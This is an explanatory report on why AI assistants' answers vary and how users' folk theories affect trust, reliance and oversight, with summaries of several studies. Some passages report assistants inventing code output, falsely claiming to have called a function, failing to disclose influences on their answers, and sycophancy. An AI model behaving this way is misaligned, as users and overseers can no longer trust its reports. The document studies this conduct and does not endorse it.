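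Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of saying "lease" with memory off and a 30% chance with it on. Two answers from the same setting will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and one answer from each setting will differ 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Memory changes the chance of "lease" by 40 percentage points but makes differing answers only 16 points more common. Comparing single answers with a friend is therefore a poor way to detect personalization, and it's better to compare how many times each answer appears under each setting.

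Even the counts can mislead, because gaps also arise by chance. If memory had no effect, and the same 20 answers fell at random into two groups of ten, a gap as large as seven against three would still occur about 18% of the time. With 30 answers per setting and the same proportions, it would occur less than 1% of the time. Ten repeats can therefore reveal a large effect but not rule out a small one. Even if a test shows no effect of memory, the assistant may still personalize its answers based on the person's location or cues in their wording.

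### How much one comparison can show

Most people have one answer of their own and one from a friend, not 40 answers in four groups. Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, shows how much they can learn from that. Suppose a user thinks there's a 50% chance that the assistant personalizes its answers to a certain question. Suppose also that two friends' answers would differ 50% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) The friends compare answers and find that they differ. The probability of personalization is now

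(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625.

The user's confidence that personalization caused the difference should rise from 50% to 62.5%. Someone who forgot that answers also differ without personalization would treat the 30% chance of that as zero and become certain.

The result depends heavily on the 30%, which has to cover every other cause. If both friends pasted in the same question and the assistant nearly always repeats itself on that subject, that figure might be 5% instead, and one difference would raise the probability to 91%. If each friend used their own wording, the figure might be 45%, and one difference would raise the probability only to 53%. Step 2 of the test gives a rough estimate of this figure for a particular question.

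More comparisons help only gradually. Suppose the friends try ten unrelated questions, to which the original percentages apply, and get different answers to five. That is exactly the rate expected with personalization, but it raises the probability of personalization only to about 71%. Without personalization, five or more answers would still differ about 15% of the time.

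## Whether folk theories are errors to correct or useful working knowledge

Few people will run dozens of chats to find out why an assistant changed its answer, so most will keep using whatever theory they have. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some treat folk theories as misconceptions that lead to mistakes and need correcting. Others treat them as practical knowledge and judge them by whether they help people get things done.

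### The case for correcting them

Lin makes the most systematic case for correction. In Lin's view, popular beliefs about language models usually start from something true and go wrong by treating two different things as one. Lin lists six:

| Belief | What is true in it | What it mixes up |
|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Models learn by predicting the next piece of text | The training method and what the finished product can do |
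| "It's the average of the internet" | Training fits the model to patterns in a vast amount of text | The whole range of possible answers and the one the user gets |
| "It just copies its training data" | Models sometimes reproduce passages | Patterns in the weights and text stored elsewhere |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | The weights stay fixed, but the product may store information | Three kinds of memory |
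| "Its safety training is a filter on a neutral model" | Some products do have separate filters | Filters and training that changes the model itself |
| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Competence and agency |

The beliefs about averages and memory matter most for understanding why answers differ. Someone who thinks a model holds one average answer to each question can't explain why identical prompts get different replies, but this is easy to explain if they think of a range of answers with different probabilities.

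Some users believe an assistant keeps a growing record of every chat, while others believe it starts from nothing each time. Lin corrects both misconceptions by separating the weights, the context and the product's stored memory. Suppose somebody tells an assistant in March that they are vegetarian, and in April it gives them a recipe for beef stew. The March chat didn't change the weights and isn't in the April context, and the product's memory feature either didn't save the fact or didn't insert it. A user who believes the assistant records every chat would instead think it ignored what it knew. The user can check the list of saved memories or mention being vegetarian again. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, instead of whether "the model" remembers.

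Lin expects the misconceptions to cause mistakes, such as trusting an assistant to have learned from a chat, but the article is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often they do. In one of its examples, a crude belief seems to do little harm. The American Psychological Association warns in its publishing policy that an AI tool's operator "will likely have access to" whatever people enter. Lin rightly objects that this lumps together products with very different storage rules, but someone who believes the warning will keep confidential manuscripts out of chatbots, which is the safe choice for anyone who hasn't read the rules.

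### Misconceptions in real programming chats

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistaken beliefs in what people typed to AI assistants. The study used WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. The site gave the models no web search, no way to run code and no memory of earlier chats, so the researchers knew what the assistant couldn't do.

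Language models screened 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python and flagged likely cases. After removing duplicates and chats in other languages, the researchers had 754 conversations that they had checked by hand. In 450 of them, the user's request assumed at least one ability that the assistant lacked:

| Ability the user assumed | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 |
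| Working out sums and equations like a calculator | 85 |
| Running code | 84 |
| Producing images, plots or sound | 62 |
| Remembering earlier chats | 8 |
| Using the user's own computer | 7 |
| Knowing about the latest software | 6 |
| Clearing the chat on command | 5 |

Some of these assumptions caused trouble. One user gave a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant couldn't open the link, so it guessed some of the column names, and when the program crashed it told the user to check the dataset. Another user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program and made up its output, which showed two combinations. Both added up to 389, but each included a number that wasn't on the list.

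The assistant often left the mistake uncorrected. By an automated count, it explicitly said it couldn't do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The share was 62.9% when people wanted images or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they expected it to read a web page. This is perhaps because a text-only assistant can make up a summary of a page but can't produce a picture. Of the people who assumed web access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while nobody repeated a request for images in a second conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people correct a belief when they can see that it is wrong, but note that users who got a flat refusal may have left the site.

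These are counts of requests rather than beliefs, since a user may paste in a link just to see what happens. The study also contains little about varying answers. The researchers had considered looking for users who were surprised by them, but few people in the logs repeated a prompt.

Many of the beliefs in the table would be correct today, because many assistants can now search the web, run code and make images. Some were already correct for other products at the time. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python in 2023, at first only as an option for paying subscribers. A user could therefore make the same request on two websites and be right about what the assistant could do on only one of them, even if the chat boxes looked alike.

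### The thermostat theory that was wrong but worked

O'Brien and colleagues count it as a misconception when a user wrongly believes that a tool has some ability. They also cite a definition from computing education research of a misconception as an understanding that is inadequate for many practical programming contexts. By that definition, a false belief that works well enough in practice may not be a misconception.

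The classic example of a folk theory concerns the home thermostat. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan and named two views of how it works. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. In the feedback theory, it turns the furnace on and off to keep the house at a set temperature. Engineers accept only the feedback theory. From a few small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory.

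The valve theory often leads people to do sensible things. They turn the heating up in colder weather. A thermostat ought to make this unnecessary, but in many houses some rooms still get colder. They also set the dial very high when they come home to a cold house. This doesn't warm the air any faster, but when the air reaches the right temperature, people still feel cold because their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold. Letting the air get warmer than that for a while makes them comfortable sooner.

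The valve theory also correctly predicts that lower settings use less fuel, though for the wrong reason. The actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat. One woman turned her thermostat down to save fuel. Her husband, who held the feedback theory, argued that this saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again. He was right about the thermostat but overlooked heat loss. Similarly, students who learn that a language model always selects the most probable next word know part of the mechanism but not the part that makes answers differ.

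Kempton didn't conclude that people should keep the valve theory, which encourages them to keep adjusting the dial and wastes fuel if they forget to turn it back down. People can improve the feedback theory by adding facts about heat loss, whereas they eventually have to abandon the valve theory. But Kempton worried that if everyone switched to a simple feedback theory, many would stop turning the heating down at night, which would waste far more fuel than adjusting the dial did.

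The study provides only weak evidence that the theories caused the behaviour. The thermostat records came from 26 houses in New Jersey whose occupants Kempton hadn't interviewed, and the article examines the records of only two houses. Kempton acknowledges that constant adjustments could also come from a family arguing about the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed 47 flats for a year and classed 24.5% of the households as making few or no adjustments, so no theory can have guided those households' use of their controls much.

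### Knowing how without knowing why

Cotter (2022), in *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, argues that research has focused too much on what people can state. Cotter uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "know that" and "know how". A person may know that a platform favours certain videos, or may know how to get a video seen without being able to put that knowledge into words. Cotter calls knowing how to get things done around algorithms "practical knowledge", and adds that people's communities shape it.

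Cotter's case was BreadTube, a loose network of left-wing YouTubers and their viewers who want to counter far-right videos. Cotter studied their online discussions and interviewed 20 members, mostly in early 2020. The article also mentions earlier research on people who avoid writing certain names or keywords to resist a platform's algorithms.

Someone who always opens a new chat before asking an assistant for a second opinion has useful working knowledge, even if they have never heard of a context. But a useless habit can feel just like a useful one. People who routinely threaten an assistant also believe they know how to get good answers, but experiments on threats mostly contradict them. Interviews can show what people do and why it makes sense to them, but not whether it works.

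DeVito (2021) writes that people who rely on social platforms need folk theories "that guide them in a useful direction". To find out whether a theory does that, researchers have to compare what it leads people to expect with what the system does.

### When people can predict an algorithm

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, made this comparison for social media feeds. They propose that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning the idea behind its behaviour comes to mind easily, as likes do because every post displays them. It must be compact, meaning a single idea describes its behaviour. "Engagement" can cover likes, views and shares, but no single idea covers likes, politeness and recency. It must also be aligned, meaning the person and the algorithm apply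 the idea in the same way. For example, most people agree on which post is newer but not on which is funnier.

They tested this on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant saw a feed ranked one way, with no explanation. Participants then practised on pairs of new posts, choosing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Then they did the same without feedback. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right.

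Participants averaged 85% when predicting rankings that met all three conditions and 54% on the others. The two groups' scores did not overlap, as participants scored 79.6% on the hardest ranking in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second. Technical complexity made little difference. Participants could predict rankings by writing quality or extreme toxicity, which relied on large AI models, but not a ranking by the proportion of commas, which only required counting.

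Part of this result is almost true by definition, because anyone who has found the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The more informative finding is that people seldom found the idea when a condition was missing. Only 133 participants described their ranking well, and 125 of them had a ranking that met all three conditions.

When the ranking didn't use likes and similar counts, 44% of participants still thought it did, probably because they expected this of any feed. More than 50 people added factors to their theory when its predictions were wrong. People who listed several factors usually didn't say how the factors combined, which makes such theories hard to disprove and hard to use.

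These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. People whose description fully matched the ranking got 97.5% of their predictions right, and people whose description was completely wrong got 55%. But 8% of participants got at least 80% right with little or no idea of the real rule. One woman got 87% by predicting that the post with fewer words would come first, although the ranking she was shown used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked by coincidence on that set of posts and could have failed on another. People who thought a ranking by likes was based on retweets predicted just as accurately as if they had known the real rule, because the two gave the same order for every pair. Their mistake would matter only if a post got many likes and few retweets.

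### Whether an assistant meets the three conditions

Popowski and colleagues didn't test chat assistants, personalized systems or algorithms that change over time, but their conditions suggest when people should be able to predict an assistant's answers. They mention asking a language model whether a post is about politics. Most people could predict its answer because they would classify the post the same way.

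It's much harder to predict when an assistant will change its answer. Users readily think of wording as a cause, but they can't see the system prompt or what the memory feature has inserted. No single idea covers all the causes either. Random sampling also limits how closely users' theories can match the assistant's behavior, much as noise did when the researchers added it to some of the rankings. The ranking by likes was the easiest to predict, but accuracy fell to slightly above 60% when the like counts were noisy.

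Some narrower beliefs come closer to meeting the conditions. "It tends to agree with me" is a single, familiar idea, and it matches what models did in most sycophancy tests. A user who believes this can predict which way an answer is likely to shift when they announce a decision, but not whether it will shift in a particular case. Even a good theory can become outdated, as some Claude Code users found when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort.

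### Whether explaining the system helps

If people can't tell from a system's behaviour how it works, the obvious remedy is to explain it. Springer and Whittaker tried this with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative writing is. It uses a list of 600 words, each with its own weight, and updates its rating as the user types. One version showed only a meter with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word to show how it had affected that rating.

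Twelve students first wrote about an emotional experience. One, who had seen only the meter, complained of having no way to interpret it. After seeing the colours, the student correctly worked out that the program assessed the text word by word, and that it had rated "my best friend getting arrested" as partly positive because of the words "best friend". Another student had assumed the meter showed the ratio of positive to negative words. The colours didn't fit this, and the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart".

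A further experiment with 41 people found the same split. Among those who disagreed with the overall verdict, people who saw the coloured words rated the program as more accurate than people who saw only the meter. Among those who agreed with the verdict, the coloured words lowered the ratings because they drew attention to individual errors.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version. About a quarter of those who chose the plain meter said it took the whole context of their writing into account. It didn't, because both versions made the same calculation. These people thought the program was more sophisticated than it was because they knew less about how it worked.

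The experiments measured how accurate people thought the E-meter was, not whether they could predict its output, so a loss of confidence doesn't mean the explanation failed. The program was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average. A participant who noticed that it treated "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled" had learned something true about it. The student who gave up a theory of how it worked was also right to do so, because the theory was false. The program gave some words much more weight than others, so one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, as another student eventually realized.

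Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with a simple explanation and letting people ask for more. For example, an assistant could show a short note whenever an answer uses a saved memory, with a link to that memory.

### Asking the assistant to explain itself

Users can also ask the assistant why it gave an answer, but there are reasons to distrust the reply. In the field audit, ChatGPT often denied knowing users' names. In one of the chats that O'Brien and colleagues read, a user playing a chess-like game told the assistant to call a random function to choose the rook's moves, and it reported that the function had returned the number 3. When the user pressed it on whether it had really called the function, it replied that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

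Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) tested such explanations more systematically. They gave eleven leading models factual questions along with an answer the user supposedly favoured. Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information it had used.

To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with the suggestion present but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had originally given some other answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out cases in between. This measure is rough because, with only four repeats, a model that would give the suggested answer half the time anyway has a 31% chance of giving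 it no more than once.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn very little from its statements about whether a suggestion had mattered. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of those that had made no difference.

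Zhou and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a score called balanced accuracy. It averages the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledges and the share of other suggestions that it rightly leaves out. GPT-5.5 scores (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%. None of the eleven models scored higher, and random guessing would score 50%.

Training can improve these statements. The researchers fine-tuned four fairly small open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line to match the removal test's result. The models' scores rose to between 85% and 90%. But a model trained to mention the influence in its reasoning scored 74% there and only 50% in the final answer, which is the part users normally read. Training on user suggestions alone also made a model worse at reporting the influence of other material, such as retrieved passages.

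The trained models may only have learned which kinds of answer tend to depend on a suggestion, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models can observe their own workings. Users still learn more from the removal test than from the assistant's own account, and they can run a version of it by asking again in several new chats without including their opinion.

### How to settle the dispute

The disagreement is largely about how to judge a theory. Researchers usually ask people to describe how an assistant works, then compare the description with the real mechanism. They could instead ask people to predict what an assistant will do, as Popowski and colleagues did for feeds.

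A study could show participants a prompt, tell them that two people sent it in new chats with memory off, and ask how likely the two answers are to differ. Suppose the true figure is 30%. Someone who thinks the assistant looks answers up would say 0%, and someone who understands sampling might say 30%. A yes-or-no question about whether the answers will differ wouldn't distinguish these two participants, because both would say "no" and be right 70% of the time.

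The Brier score would separate them. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what happens, counting a difference as 1 and a match as 0, so lower is better. The person who says 0% scores 0.30, and the person who says 30% scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

Someone with no theory who says 50% scores 0.25, so on this question believing in a database would be worse than having no theory.

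The study should then change something, such as by switching memory on, adding the user's opinion to the prompt or moving to a different assistant. A rule that had worked by coincidence, like putting shorter posts first, would probably stop working, but an accurate account of the mechanism should still help people predict the answers. If people with accurate accounts predicted no better after the change, there would be little practical reason to correct everyone else. None of the studies described so far has tried this with a chat assistant.

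Folk theories can't be judged only by how well they predict an assistant's answers, because some mistakes never affect those predictions. Someone who deletes a saved memory of their medical history may think this also removes the original chat from the company's training data. They may predict the assistant's replies correctly and still be wrong about what has happened to their medical history. Only an accurate description of where the product stores information would correct that mistake.

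## How these beliefs affect trust and reliance

What people believe about why an assistant's answers differ can affect how they use those answers. Suppose an assistant tells someone to lease their next car, then a week later tells them to buy one. They may ignore both answers if they think the change is a sign of guessing, or prefer the second if they think the assistant has got to know them better.

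Researchers measure these effects through stated trust and reliance. People report stated trust by rating a sentence such as "The agent is trustworthy", while reliance is usually how often a person's final answer matches the assistant's. The two can differ, because someone who distrusts an assistant may follow it anyway if they have no better source, and someone who says they trust it may still check its answers. For example, most participants in the field audit said they wanted personalization off, but that doesn't show whether they would have rejected a personalized answer. Satisfaction is no better a measure, since people liked their feeds more with placebo controls that did nothing useful.

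Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so more reliance isn't always better. The equivalent for trust is calibration, which *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Bush and colleagues, 2025) describes as a match between how trustworthy people think a system is and how reliable it is.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that separates appropriate reliance from mere agreement. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, and an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictitious assistant. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong, without telling the participants. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with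 both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People tended to agree more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.)

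Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Kim and colleagues varied both features at random, so the experiment shows that the features caused these differences.

Whether sources or explanations help people more depends on how often the assistant is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they had only sources and 47.7% when they had only explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have answered 69.2% correctly with only sources and 72.1% with only explanations. People who use a mostly reliable assistant can therefore do well by agreeing with it, even if they are poor at spotting its mistakes.

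Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click on them. This is only a correlation, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general.

### When an answer contradicts itself

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

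These contradictions arose by accident in Kim and colleagues' answers to three questions, and people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. To address this problem, researchers in the follow-up experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* used the same kind of question and prepared consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers. They randomly assigned these explanations to 604 people. Agreement was 85.2% when the explanation was consistent and 62.3% when it contradicted itself.

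Contradictions make people rely on an answer less, but this may not make their reliance more appropriate. The 23-point drop is an average across right and wrong answers, and the statistical model assumed that contradictions had the same effect on both. People who reject every answer that contains a contradiction will reject some right ones. Participants were still quite trusting, since they went along with more than half of the answers that contained contradictions.

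These experiments tested contradictions within one answer, where both statements are on the screen. Users who wonder why an assistant gives different answers are usually comparing separate replies, and the evidence on those comparisons is weaker. It includes a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong.

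Some participants in that study said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident when it changed one. One wanted to know whether Tesla showed its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT gave the year as 2008 and then as 2006, so the participant asked several more questions and got the right answer. But participants seldom changed their answers when their confidence changed. When they tried the same tasks again with follow-up prompts, their confidence changed in 27 of 47 cases, and they changed their answer in only three.

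### Seeing ten answers at once

Most assistants show one answer at a time, so users may not realize how much the answers vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested how people respond to seeing this variation. They gave each of 19 people at their university one question and showed them a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same prompt, and another ten with similar passages highlighted. Each time, participants rated how much they trusted the model and how humanlike it seemed.

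The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on these ratings. The study had only 19 participants, who saw answers to four different questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In interviews, participants said they used agreement among the answers as a check. One, who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that after always getting the same main answer, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought the consistency meant the model might be using "a reliable source or database". Consistent answers can therefore strengthen the belief that an assistant looks answers up.

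People interpreted disagreement among the answers in opposite ways. One participant took it to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the variety showed how much the model knew. A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted ten answers more than one because they would always include something to approve of. That is a reasonable way to choose among suggestions, but for a factual question it would mean picking the answer you already believed.

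One of the questions was a logic puzzle that shows the danger of going with the majority. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, because she has a brother and he is older than she is. But in a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira. Some then contradict themselves, and one ends by choosing Clarissa.

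Agreement between repeated answers is still evidence that they are correct, since a model's answers tend to vary when it is uncertain. But repeated answers come from the same weights and so share the same mistakes. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. On 80% of questions it gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and on the other 20% it gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten. A single answer is then right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If a user asks three times and gets the same answer each time, the chance that it is right is

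(0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³) / (0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.9³) ≈ 80%.

Asking seven more times and getting the same answer wouldn't raise the chance that the answer is right above 80%, because by then the user knows which answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions. By contrast, if three independent sources were each right 74% of the time and all agreed, their answer would be right about 96% of the time. Someone who has asked an assistant twice and got the same answer will usually learn more from a good outside source than from asking a third time.

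### A chatbot with the university's name on it

A German university put its own name and colours on a chatbot that by default ran GPT-4o, the model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and staff there in March 2025. The 116 who regularly used both chatbots trusted the university's more, giving it an average trust rating of 3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also reported fewer hallucinations (made-up or false statements) from the university's chatbot, with ratings of 3.23 for it and 3.85 for ChatGPT. They found the two about equally useful.

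Hannig and colleagues think the university's branding may have acted as a cue for trust, because people could see the university as a provider with no financial motive. This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't randomized, and the chatbots differed in many other ways. The university didn't allow chats to be used for training models, which is a good reason to trust its chatbot more. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for study or work, while they also used ChatGPT for private purposes and used it more often.

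The university had also set the temperature to zero, which makes answers more repeatable. Users who noticed this might have taken it as a sign of accuracy, although the survey had no question about this.

The difference in trust didn't appear between people who used only one of the chatbots (70 used the university's and 217 used ChatGPT). The higher trust may therefore depend on having both to compare, or people who use both may differ from the rest. The difference in reported hallucinations appeared in both comparisons.

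Users don't seem to have been right that the university's chatbot made fewer mistakes. Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions that tend to attract false answers to each chatbot, and the university's gave a false answer to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. A gap of six could easily be chance, but nothing in this test suggests that the university's chatbot was more accurate. (On a larger test of recognizing false statements, it did slightly better, at 71.9% to 70.1%.)

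Even so, the extra trust may not have led to extra reliance. The 116 people reported being about equally careful with both chatbots, for instance about checking important information elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because it relies on people's own reports and their answers to the three questions about caution weren't very consistent with one another.

### When the assistant remembers the user

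The experiment in *Tailored to you* is a better test of whether personalization affects reliance, because the Google DeepMind researchers assigned personalization at random. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept nothing between sessions for one group, received summaries of each person's earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third.

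Participants didn't know which version they had, but those with a personalized chatbot were clearly more likely to say that it seemed to know them. The experiment therefore changed the chatbot and also strengthened the belief that it knew its user.

After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected ten cents for each use that was physically possible and another $2 if all of them were. An assistant offered suggestions, some of which were impossible. People who had used a personalized chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions than people who had used the ordinary one. The estimated differences were 0.12 and 0.17 suggestions per person, with margins of error extending to only a little over half a suggestion.

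Personalization also had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they had disclosed, or how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice. These results don't rule out small effects, and the paperclip task is a poor proxy for a serious decision, such as one about a marriage. But they weaken the case that a few days of personalization will make people accept bad suggestions.

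People whose chatbot had remembered their conversations accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more of the *plausible* paperclip uses. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran. If the difference is real, it isn't a sign of overreliance, because people should accept uses that work.

After the first session, both personalized groups also said they were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them so soon. But on the first day, the group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarize, and the researchers acknowledge that the different instructions to the chatbot may explain the result instead.

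Ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness rose over the five days of the study, whether or not it was personalized. A user who trusts an assistant more since switching on memory may therefore trust it more only because they have used it for longer. It is less certain that repeated use caused the rise, since every group used a chatbot and the topic changed each day.

Personalization may still encourage users to believe that an assistant has a mind. *Tailored to you* summarizes an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which giving a chatbot access to previous chats did not make it more appealing to users or affect their social or emotional health. But users did see it as more of a friend and less of a tool, and they became more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious.

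### Machines, tools and companions

To test whether believing that an AI has a mind affects reliance, researchers have to change the belief and then see what people do. The first experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* shows that a short video can change it. The researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and described how they generate text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions.

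Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or getting tired. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The effect appeared again in a new sample nine months later. The companion video made viewers somewhat more open to the idea that a model has a mind, but they still gave low ratings for emotions.

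Stronger belief that the models have minds did not go with more trust in their outputs. People who watched the companion video rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video.

The follow-up experiment measured how much people relied on Theta's answers to factual questions. People agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 74.4% after the tool video, and the groups did not differ significantly overall. So the companion video, which raised belief in a mind, didn't make people noticeably more likely to accept factual answers. The result could be different for personal advice, where it matters more whether the adviser seems to understand or care.

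The machine video did affect reliance when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 87.3% of consistent answers and 57.1% of contradictory ones, a larger drop than in the group that saw no video. The researchers suggest that thinking of a model as a machine helps people stay alert. However, the video hadn't reduced people's belief that the model has a mind compared with watching nothing, so a change in that belief probably doesn't explain the larger drop. Learning how a model produces text may have made people more willing to accept that it could contradict itself.

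Using an assistant can also change what people believe about it. The researchers randomized whether people rated Theta's mental capacities before or after answering the questions with it. Among those who saw the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, was 5.83 for people who rated Theta before using it and 5.41 for those who rated it after. Half of Theta's explanations were self-contradictory, which may have made it seem less intelligent.

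### Telling people what the assistant wants

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) tested the effect of beliefs about an AI's motives. The MIT-led researchers had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told a random third of the participants that the chatbot cared about users, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

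Each chatbot was identical for everyone who used it, but what people were told about GPT-3's motives affected how much they trusted it. According to the study's supplementary data, the average trust rating was 5.13 out of 7 among people told that it cared, 4.59 among those told it had no motives and 3.81 among those told its motives were manipulative. The introduction made no significant difference to trust in ELIZA, which all groups rated at around 2, apparently because it made little sense.

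MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told that a chatbot was caring came to believe it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did.

The differences are much larger when the researchers group people by the motive they perceived. Among GPT-3 users, those who thought the chatbot cared gave it 5.17 for trust, and those who thought it was manipulative gave it 2.38. But this is only a correlation. People who perceived manipulation were also more likely to say that the chatbot often made no sense, so a bad conversation may have caused the suspicion.

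The same caution applies to the study's claim that belief and conversation reinforce each other. When people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, their messages and its replies both became more negative during the conversation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop, in which a suspicious user writes more coldly, gets a colder reply and becomes more suspicious. That is plausible, because a language model responds to the tone of the text in its context. But the analysis grouped people by what they had come to believe, so the chatbot's cold replies could have made them suspicious in the first place.

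If users' beliefs about an assistant change how they write to it, and this changes its answers, those beliefs could help cause the differences they are supposed to explain. Two friends with opposite beliefs about the assistant's motives would then get different answers, and each friend's conversation would seem to confirm what they already believed.

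## How these beliefs affect oversight and the reporting of failures

How users explain a bad answer can also affect whether they tell anyone about it. This matters for oversight, the ability of users, researchers and authorities to notice, check and correct what an assistant does. Companies can't test every question before release, and outsiders can't see most conversations, so many failures will be discovered only if users report them.

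Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The assistant says 30 days, but local law requires 60. Before anyone can fix this, the tenant has to notice the mistake, decide that it isn't just their own problem, find somewhere to report it, and give enough detail for someone else to find the cause.

### Noticing the failure

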